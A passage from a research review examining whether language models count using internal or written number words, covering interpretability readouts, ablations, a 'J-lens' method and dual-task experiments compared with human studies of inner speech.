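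Results from Llama-3.2-3B support this fairly well. The model answered 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words. When Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average output on other prompts, the answers for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words became 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Three of these are right and the others are off by one, so a nearly correct count was available without the block.

The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B is weaker. Zeroing the block changed its answer to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words and never produced the right number. The leading number before the block was 12 for every length tested from 7 to 15, so the block replaced a correct leading answer only for the list of 12 words, and even that 12 didn't come from tracking the length. The readout may have detected the count in a form that the model couldn't turn into a numeral.

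The accuracy of a readout is a poor guide to whether the model answers correctly. In the final layers of the two models that counted correctly, R² was only 0.86 and 0.84, which implies a typical error of about one and a half words. R² was higher in one model that counted incorrectly. Venkatesh fitted each readout to just 13 prompts, in which a longer list always meant a longer prompt, so some of the high scores may reflect prompt length.

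In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Datta and colleagues studied how models count the letters in a word. According to Dai and Fan's summary, the network encodes the number of letters early, and the last feed-forward blocks suppress that number.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, places the problem even later, in the step that turns the final state into a numeral. Retraining only the weights that score the digits raised accuracy on four tasks to between 60.7% and 100% when the model had to produce a digit next, but the model was never right when it could write freely. A small change to the attention weights raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1%. Garcia takes this as evidence that the model "knows the count" and can't express it. But the attention change affected how information moves through the network before the output step, so the count may not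 have been reaching that step in usable form. The extra training might also have taught the model a better way to count.

Dai and Fan looked inside larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, as the models counted rows of identical letters. At lengths the models could handle, the count read from the early layers, once rounded, matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, the accuracy of this readout had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

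They then applied the same readouts to rows beyond each model's capacity. In five of the six models, the early estimate rose by only three to five for every ten extra letters, and in the sixth it barely rose. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count went up. None of the layers they tested still gave the exact count. But they had fitted these readouts to shorter rows. If the count follows a curve, as line length does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a straight-line readout could level off or fall for longer rows even though the state still encodes the count. The falling estimate may therefore exaggerate how much information the last layer has lost.

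When Dai and Fan changed the count along the readout's direction at the final token, the answer almost never moved. When they copied the entire final-layer state from another prompt, the answer changed to match that prompt, even after they restored the readable part to its original value. The answer must therefore have depended on the rest of the state, not on the readable count.

The edits had more effect at the letters themselves. Shifting the internal count at every letter, from the middle layers onward, moved the answer in three of the six models by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. For counts beyond the models' capacities, it moved the answer by at most 0.1. The other three models' answers didn't move.

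A further test replaced the model's states at the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of another length, then let the row continue. A model that carries a running total should continue counting from the other row's total, as Qwen2.5-7B did with short lists. In 10 of 13 cases gpt-oss-20b did exactly this, as did Gemma-4-26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. These models evidently carry some kind of running total forward, though not reliably.

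Venkatesh, Datta and colleagues, and Dai and Fan all find that the count is easier to read from the model's early or middle layers than to get from its answer. Venkatesh reports that the count stays accurate until a late block replaces it, and Datta and colleagues also trace the error to the last blocks. Dai and Fan, however, report that once the row is too long, the count is already inexact in the early layers and the later layers make it worse.

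Llama-3.2-3B's miscount of ten apples separated by spaces may be a different kind of failure from the ones Dai and Fan found. The model counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, so ten items were not too many for it. The spaces seem to have triggered a fixed wrong response. Dai and Fan put commas between their letters and made the rows longer until each model failed. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) makes a related criticism of Venkatesh, Garcia, and Datta and colleagues for not comparing the wrong numbers that different models give to the same prompts. It makes that comparison and finds that models from different training families give different wrong numbers, which wouldn't be expected if the cause were a general loss of information in long lists.

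A model that gives a wrong count without written steps may have counted correctly but failed to report the result, or it may never have had an exact count. Writing out steps could help in either case, but for different reasons.

### What changes when the model writes a list

Shan and colleagues compared direct answers with written reasoning inside two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, as they counted city scores scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. They first measured which records the model attended to at the moment of answering. If pⱼ is the share of this attention that goes to record j, the effective number of records is

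exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

This measure equals 10 when a head attends equally to ten records and 1 when it attends to only one. In the selected heads, it averaged about 80% of the number of records in the passage. A model that answers directly therefore draws on most of the records at once, much as the theoretical methods that count by averaging do.

Removing these heads changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, and Gemma's by 24.7%. Removing random heads from the same layers changed the answers by only 4% and 6%.

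When the models reasoned in writing, other heads attended mainly to one record at a time, the one the model needed for the line it was about to write. Removing these heads raised failures to write the correct next record by 60 percentage points for Qwen and 80 for Gemma, while removing random heads raised them by 10 and 6.7. With these heads removed, the final count failed in every case. But removing random heads for the rest of the reply also raised failures in the final count, by 37 and 57 points, so the effect on the next record is the clearer result.

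Written lists also made the model's place in the count easier to read from its internal states. Shan and colleagues averaged Qwen's states at each position from first to tenth, then assigned each new state to the closest average, a method that would be right 10% of the time by chance. It identified the correct position 46% of the time for direct answers, using the states at the records in the passage, and 98% of the time for written reasoning, using the states at the items in the list.

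This comparison is biased in favour of writing because the lists were numbered. A classifier could identify "7. Seoul" as the seventh item simply because the model had just written a 7. In another comparison, which partly avoids this problem, Shan and colleagues fitted the same kind of classifier to the state just before the final answer, using passages about cities, and tested it on passages about flowers. Its accuracy fell by 17 points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma when the models answered directly, but by only 2 points for Qwen and not at all for Gemma when they reasoned first. After a written list, the internal count depends less on what the model was counting.

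To test whether models keep their place without numerals, the researchers used unnumbered lists. They replaced the state at one item with the state at the next, for example the fifth city's with the sixth's. If the model uses this state to keep its place, it should then skip the sixth city and write the seventh. Qwen did this in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers copied each state onto itself, the skip occurred in none of Qwen's trials and two of Gemma's. After a successful skip, the models almost always continued in order from the new place.

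So the models keep track of their place in a list without writing numbers, but they may not be counting. As Shan and colleagues acknowledge, the state at the sixth city also contains information about that city. A model could use this information to find the city in the passage and move on to the next record, without tracking how many came before. Copying in the sixth state from a passage with different cities would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that keeps a count would still move on to the seventh record, but the information about the city would be no help because that city isn't in the new passage.

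In the last experiment, Shan and colleagues tested where the final total comes from. They left the model's finished list unchanged and, before the model gave its total, zeroed the states at either the original records or the written list.

| What the researchers zeroed | Qwen3-8B correct | Gemma-4-E4B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 70% |
| The records in the passage | 97% | 70% |
| The written list | 1% | 15% |

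This is some of the best evidence that models use their written steps when they count, because they no longer needed the original records once a list was in place. But the result concerns the internal states at the list, which may hold more information than the printed words. In the study that divided lists of words with vertical bars, swapping such states changed the total even though the written numerals stayed the same.

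Written reasoning can also undo a change to the model's internal state. Dai and Fan gave Gemma-4-26B a series of swaps between objects and replaced the model's internal states at the last swap with those from a different series. Its direct answers moved toward the other series in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. With reasoning on, the model reread the text and recovered the original answer in 38 of 39 cases. This result fits their explanation of why reasoning helps less with rows of identical letters.

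### Numbers that a model is ready to say

People can count in words without speaking or writing, and a model might do something similar within a forward pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method for finding words that a model is ready to say but hasn't said. It measures how a small change to a state h at layer ℓ would affect the final-layer states at that position and later ones, and averages the effect over a thousand unrelated texts:

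Jℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hℓ

Multiplying a state by Jℓ and then applying the model's usual scoring step ranks words. The top-ranked words are those that the state would, in most contexts, make the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers call this method the J-lens. They call the part of the state made up of a few such words, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's states.

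When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, number words appeared in its J-space. After a line of 40 characters, "forty" ranked high in the middle layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Without the instruction, the right number almost never appeared. The spread of nearby numbers looks more like an estimate than like the single number a person reaches by counting aloud.

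They then gave the model the same passages with three different tasks. It had to continue the text with line breaks in the right places, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. For each task, they also replaced any number in the forties in the J-space with the matching number in the sixties. In one passage, the results were:

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal answer | After the swap |
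|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right width | No change |
| Give the number of characters | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. The model needs the length of the line for all three tasks, but number words appeared only when it had to report the number or do something further with it. For line breaks, it relied on a count outside the J-space, presumably something like the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The answer to the third task is a single letter, so the number words there weren't just the model preparing its next output.

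Number words can also hold intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out steps, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens ranking in successively later layers. A model could add up partial counts in the same way. Writing out steps seems to reduce the need to hold results internally. Deleting the strongest words from the J-space lowered Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems much more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning.

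Whether a number in the J-space is verbal depends on what "verbal" means. The number isn't written out, so a model that relies on such numbers can count without written steps. But when people count silently, their counting is still verbal because it uses number words. The first-letter task gives some support for comparing the model's numbers to silent counting. To answer F, the model needs the word "forty" and not just a quantity, and swapping the number changes the letter.

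There are also reasons to doubt that the model counts silently in words. The J-lens finds states that lead a model to say a word, so it would pick up "forty" even if the model had reached the number without words and was only preparing to report it. Similarly, a person who estimates the number of flashes in a rapid sequence needs a number word to answer. The words in the J-space may also not belong to a particular language. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared there, and swapping it for "long" changed the Chinese answer. This looks more like a concept that the J-lens labels with a word than like silent speech.

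Numbers are also a difficult case for the method. In a broader test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in simple questions. Of these, number words were the most weakly present in the J-space, and swapping them worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the tokens for number words. If the second is true, the absence of numbers during line breaking is weaker evidence that the count there is nonverbal.

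The character-counting swaps changed the numbers at every position at once, so they don't show whether the model gets each number from the one before, as it would have to in verbal counting. Researchers could test this by changing the silent number at only one position, as Serval did with a written tally. If every later number shifted by the same amount, the model would be using number words to count. If the later numbers stayed correct, the words would only be labels for a count that the model keeps in another form.

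## Dual-task experiments on models, and where the analogy with people fails

Psychologists can't read the number words in a person's head or swap one for another, so they rely on verbal interference. Researchers have also given language models two tasks at once. One study tested whether counting shares a limited capacity with other tasks. Another mixed sums into sentences to see how models read under load, and a third had a model do arithmetic silently while it copied text. None of these experiments was designed to stop a model from using number words while it counted.

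### Counting with a second task in the prompt

Dai and Fan put an extra task before a row of letters and measured how far a model's counting capacity fell. The model had to reply with two numbers, the answer to the extra task and then the count. One extra task was to follow a chain of pointers, where each entry identifies the next one to look up. Another was to apply a rule to a row of digits, such as changing every 2 to a 5, and say how many 5s there would then be. A third used the same kind of rule on a two-dimensional grid.

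Extra text might make counting harder even if it gives the model no extra work. To check this, Dai and Fan added two controls, a grid whose answer was already in the prompt and an encyclopedic passage with an easy question about one fact. They set the row and grid tasks at 60% of the size each model could handle alone, and measured capacity five times in each condition. The table gives the averages, with the ratio to counting alone in brackets.

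| Text before the letters | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 357 | 95 |
| Control: grid with its answer given | 324 (0.91) | 88 (0.93) |
| Control: passage with a question | 367 (1.03) | 85 (0.90) |
| Pointer chain | 332 (0.93) | 63 (0.67) |
| Rule for a row | 387 (1.08) | 87 (0.92) |
| Rule for a grid | 291 (0.81) | 84 (0.89) |

Only the pointer chain's effect on Claude Sonnet 5 is well established. All five measurements were between 62 and 64, and the model followed the chain correctly every time. The difference from the control grid (p = 0.001) remains significant after correcting for the six task-model combinations.

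Gemini 3.7 Flash did worst with the grid rule, but its capacity varied so much between measurements that Dai and Fan couldn't distinguish the rule's effect from that of the control grid (p = 0.24). They would need about 24 measurements per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. With five measurements per condition, the row rule didn't reduce Gemini's capacity, and it reduced Sonnet's no more than the controls did. Their first round, with one measurement per condition, had misleadingly suggested losses of 36% for Gemini and 28% for Sonnet.

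Even Sonnet's loss may not come from a shared capacity. The model also stopped at 63 letters in one of the five measurements with the reading passage, and at 64 in a separate repeat of plain counting. It seems to have a weak spot there that occasionally stops it even without a demanding second task, and the pointer chain may make it fail there every time. Varying the chain's length would help to distinguish these explanations. A longer chain should lower the limit further if the chain uses up capacity, but leave it near 64 if the chain exposes a weak spot.

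The two models also differ in which task interfered most. A model can easily describe its place in a pointer chain, but a half-changed grid is harder to describe. If we treat the chain as a verbal task and the grid as a spatial one, Sonnet's pattern resembles that of a person who counts in words, while Gemini's is, if anything, the opposite. But every task reached the models as text, and Dai and Fan did not design the pair as verbal and spatial. They conclude only that the results fit a shared resource and don't rule out other kinds of interference.

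Sonnet may also have prioritized the count over the grid, a trade-off that a study scoring only the count would miss. The grid rule hurt its count no more than the controls did, but Sonnet got the grid right only 65% of the time, even though the grid was well within the size it could handle alone.

Dai and Fan repeated the experiment with three open models that answered directly, but it didn't work as a test. The models got the row and grid tasks right at most 7% of the time, so there was little sign that they were doing a second task. The controls alone still cut Qwen3.6-35B's capacity roughly in half, and one of them cut Gemma-4-26B's by 22%. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, counted further with the extra text than without it. Text in front of a row can therefore reduce how far a model counts even when it adds no second task.

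### Sums between the words of a sentence

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed two tasks more closely by putting sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". They then asked a yes-or-no question about the sentence. They tested seven models with no sums, with sums to ignore and with sums to solve. Ignoring the sums is a good control because the model reads the same sentence and sums as when it has to solve them.

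Half the sentences were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." People under mental load are more likely to take such a sentence to mean its sensible version. Emura and Sugawara therefore measured how much accuracy on implausible sentences lagged behind accuracy on plausible ones, and whether solving the sums widened this gap:

extra reliance on plausibility = gap when solving sums − gap when ignoring sums

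The gap generally widened for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, although the last two were close to 100% accurate in every condition. For the other four models, ignoring the sums did about as much harm as solving them. But when the right answer was "yes", the gap was wider for all seven models when there were sums to solve.

Emura and Sugawara also tested people. They recruited 33 and kept the 14 who showed they could do the tasks. The gap was 6.4 percentage points when people solved the sums and 3.5 when they ignored them. This difference is in the same direction as GPT-4o's, but the sample was too small for a statistical test. Emura and Sugawara dropped half of the sentence types from the human data, which left at most about 75 answers for each combination of condition and plausibility. The 6.4-point gap therefore has a standard error of more than 6 points.

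The people and the models also did slightly different tasks. People saw one word at a time and typed the answer to each sum as it came up. The models received the whole text at once and were prompted to write out every sum before answering the question about the sentence. With the arithmetic finished, the models could then go back to the sentence.

Writing out the sums, unlike ignoring them, also put text between the sentence and the answer, and the prompt told the models to prioritize the arithmetic. Either difference could have hurt comprehension even if the two tasks didn't compete for memory. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made this kind of error most often with 30-digit sums, which are the hardest to solve but also take up the most text. A closer control would have the model copy out a list of finished sums before it answers.

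### Arithmetic during copying

Counting silently while talking is closer to an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on 3² − 2. They used the J-lens partway through "crookedly" to see which words the model was ready to output. Words about arithmetic ranked high in the earlier layers, followed by "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, the rest of "crookedly" replaced them.

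The model could write one thing and calculate another within the same forward pass, but the researchers almost never found results of such calculations in the readout unless the prompt included an instruction to do so.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache predicted that a model would have trouble with two such hidden tasks, because holding two concepts in mind at once would cause interference. In their theory, people become conscious of something when it enters a "global workspace" that many processes in the brain can read, and this workspace can handle only one thing at a time. Anthropic invited their comments, which also appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and revised the paper partly in response to their questions.

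The results only partly support the prediction. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals, the two concepts barely interfered with each other. Where one concept was among the top ten words at a token, the other was too in 46% of cases, close to the 53% expected if they didn't affect each other. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits and calculate 3² − 2, the two appeared at the same token in only 9% of cases, against an expected 29%. The answer to the calculation reached the top five words somewhere in the reply in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only hidden task.

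Dehaene and Naccache call this a moderate loss of performance. But the model never had to give the answer, so these percentages measure how often a readout found the number, which may differ from how often the model could have used it. Dehaene and Naccache also consider it unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace. An early estimate was that the J-space held about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Later analyses found that many of these concepts belong together, and estimated that there were about six separate ideas, with one or two in each layer.

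Sonnet 4.5 seems to have dealt with the conflict by dividing the sentence between the two tasks. In one reply, citrus fruits filled the J-space during "crookedly", and the answer to the calculation did so at the word "on". A longer sentence would have given the model more tokens to divide between the tasks, whereas people get no such help from having to talk for longer.

### Keeping a model's output busy

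When someone repeats "the" while counting dots, the task occupies the person's voice but leaves the view of the dots clear. A model's output has no such separate role. The text it writes serves as its notes, and each new token also gives it another forward pass. Making a model write "the" fifty times therefore takes away its notes but adds fifty passes:

change in accuracy = gain from extra passes − cost of losing written numbers − cost of a second task

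The first term, the gain from extra passes, has no counterpart in people. That gain could make up for the loss of written numbers, so that a model appears not to need them. A direct answer contains no written numbers either, so if researchers compare the busy condition with direct answers, the middle term disappears and the experiment no longer tests whether the model needs written numbers.

Researchers can solve much of this by having software insert the words, so the model can't write anything else and doesn't have to generate them. They can then compare the inserted text with a written count of the same length. Both conditions use the same number of forward passes, so any difference must come from what the text contains. But this repeats the filler-token experiment and no longer includes a second task.

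If the model produced the words itself, it would again have a second task. Writing "the" once for each letter, or exactly fifty times, also requires counting, so the software would have to end the stream to ensure that stopping didn't depend on the model's count.

Saying "the" disrupts a person's silent counting because both use the phonological loop. There is little sign that a model's output and its internal calculations share a system in this way. In the copying experiment, the written words dominated only in the model's last layers, after it had worked out the answer. If a model counts with silent number words, filling its output might not disrupt them. Choosing a better word to repeat would not solve this problem in any of these designs, because the method depends on a shared system.

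### Letters that stay on the page

In the cup experiment by Frank and colleagues, people couldn't look back at the spools, so they had to rehearse the number. Verbal interference works by disrupting this rehearsal.

A model doesn't need to rehearse anything in its prompt. Dehaene and Naccache point out that attention can reach every past token. The letters and the materials for the second task are still available when the model answers.

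Researchers could make letters disappear by showing them to a model one at a time and deleting each before showing the next. But between forward passes, a model has only the text and the internal states stored at each token. If the researchers delete both, the model is left with only what it has written since. It would then need a written tally, but only because the experiment had removed everything else. If they delete the text and keep the stored states, the model still has access to the letters, because later passes read those states and not the printed text. This is a difference of kind between people and models, since a person can lose sight of the objects and still remember the count, while a model uses the same stored states for both seeing and remembering.

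A second task may still overload a model, even though the model has no need to rehearse. Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary experiment in which the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Deleting the contents of the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. The first word stayed in the text throughout, so being able to reread it was apparently not enough over the long gaps. A second task might interfere with whatever the J-space contributes there.

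### Two tasks, one after the other

In Dai and Fan's experiment, the second task came before the letters. A model's state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so its states at the second task are the same whether ten or a hundred letters follow. The model could finish the task before reading the letters and keep only the result. It also gave that result before the count in its reply. This is like asking someone to solve a puzzle, write down the answer and then count some beans.

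Alternating the letters with the links of a pointer chain would help, because the model couldn't finish one task before starting the other. As in Emura and Sugawara, the control would use the same text with an instruction to ignore the links. The model could be asked for the sum of the two answers, to prevent it from working them out separately. If the chain ended at 12 and there were 40 letters, the correct reply would be 52. A second control would include the 12 in the prompt, to account for the difficulty of the addition.

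Timing the tasks better removes an obvious flaw, but they still might not compete for anything in the model. The network processes many tokens in parallel, so it could handle the chain at some positions and the letters at others, much as Sonnet 4.5 divided its sentence. People can't avoid a bottleneck so easily. Dehaene and Naccache describe how attending to one thing can delay a person's perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds. A forward pass takes about the same time whatever the model computes in it, so we can't tell from response times whether one calculation had to wait for another.

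Hidden reasoning would undo these precautions. Under the grid rule, Claude Sonnet 5 used a median of about 800 reasoning tokens per reply, compared with almost none under the controls. It could have worked on the grid in writing and then counted the letters. Gemini 3.7 Flash also reasons before it answers. Reasoning can't always be switched off. Dai and Fan found eight models whose providers ignored the request. One of these, Qwen3-32B, used about 300 tokens per reply whether reasoning was set to on or off.

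Telling a model not to count may not stop it from counting either, even when it writes nothing. In the copying experiments, the J-lens found a concept or calculation more often when the prompt told the model to ignore it than when the prompt didn't mention it. The researchers compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear. A prompt that forbids counting might likewise cause the model to count a little.

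Researchers can rule out hidden text by running an open model on their own machines and allowing it to output only the final number. This ensures that no written list exists, though it doesn't rule out silent calculation. However, models that answer directly may be unable to do the second task, as happened in Dai and Fan's repeat. The researchers would first have to find a version of the task that each model can do without writing.

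### A control that is as hard but has no words

To show that words matter, an experiment needs a nonverbal task as hard as the verbal one. Frank and colleagues compared remembering letters with remembering squares in a grid, and adjusted the difficulty for each person. A text-only model would receive the squares as text too, perhaps as "row 2, column 3", so both tasks would consist of words and numerals.

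Researchers could partly solve this problem by showing a vision-language model the squares as a picture and the letters to count as text. But these models convert the picture into internal states that pass through the same layers as the text, so they may not remember squares and words separately. Researchers could first test whether remembering squares interferes more with a second spatial task than with a verbal one, and whether the reverse holds for remembering words. Without that pattern, it would be unclear whether the picture imposes a nonverbal load.

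Showing the items as pictures would make any effect of the second task harder to detect. When answering directly, many vision-language models start to miscount at fewer than eight dots, but they can often count dozens of letters in text.

Equal difficulty is easier to arrange. A model can do thousands of trials without getting tired or bored, so researchers could adjust the difficulty for each model, as Frank and colleagues did for their students. Dai and Fan similarly set the tasks at 60% of each model's capacity, but this gave GPT-5.6 Terra grids with only one to five regions. They left that model out because it had almost nothing extra to do.

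The method didn't make the tasks equally hard for Claude Sonnet 5 either, since it followed every pointer chain correctly but got a third of the grids wrong. The pointer chains were easier but reduced its counting accuracy more than the grids did, so difficulty alone can't explain the loss, unless Sonnet did worse on the grids because it prioritized counting.

The text in each condition also needs to match in length, because the controls in Dai and Fan's repeat with open models sometimes reduced performance as much as the tasks did. It is better to keep the text identical and change only the instruction, as Emura and Sugawara did, than to use different text of the same length. The replies must also match in length, or the model will get more forward passes in one condition than in the other. None of these problems is a fundamental difference between models and people, and solving them mostly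 takes more conditions and trials.

### Whether such tests are worth running

The case against dual-task experiments on models is that researchers have more direct methods. Psychologists use verbal interference only because they have no better way to take away inner speech. With a model, researchers can remove the written steps, replace them with dots, or change a single numeral and see whether the answer changes to match. With open models, they can also change the internal count. A second task adds difficulties of its own, and if the model then counts less accurately, the result doesn't show whether the task disrupted its use of number words, its attention to the letters or something else. It also can't show that a model uses its written steps, because a model doing another task hasn't written out its count.

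On the other hand, a second task requires only a prompt, so anyone can try it on a closed model. It can also reveal limits that separate tests would miss. Claude Sonnet 5 could follow a pointer chain without errors and count about 95 letters, but it could not do both in one reply. Whatever its cause, that limit matters to someone who relies on a model to keep a count while it does other work.

A lack of interference can also be more informative in models than in people. If a person counts perfectly while repeating "the", some inner speech may have survived. But if a model with hidden reasoning turned off still counts exactly when software fills its output with "the", it did not need written number words for that count. A correct answer given directly, without written steps, can show the same thing, but it doesn't show whether other text in the output would disrupt the count. A loss of accuracy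 is harder to interpret, because unrelated text can disrupt a count for many reasons.

Second tasks might be most useful for testing whether a model uses silent number words, which researchers can't remove by asking for a direct answer. A model could count the letters in a row while copying either a list of number words or a list of animal names of the same length. If it counts with silent number words, copying "ninety, four, seventeen" should interfere more than copying "badger, heron, otter". This test assumes only that similar words interfere with each other, not that the model has a separate speech channel or rehearses words.

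Copied number words could also interfere after the model has finished counting, leaving the count intact but disturbing how it reaches the answer. Dai and Fan found that, in their six open models, the count reaches the answer through the same part of the internal state that carries a number the model has copied or looked up. Researchers could check for this late interference by asking which of two rows is longer, which requires the model to compare quantities but not to produce a number.
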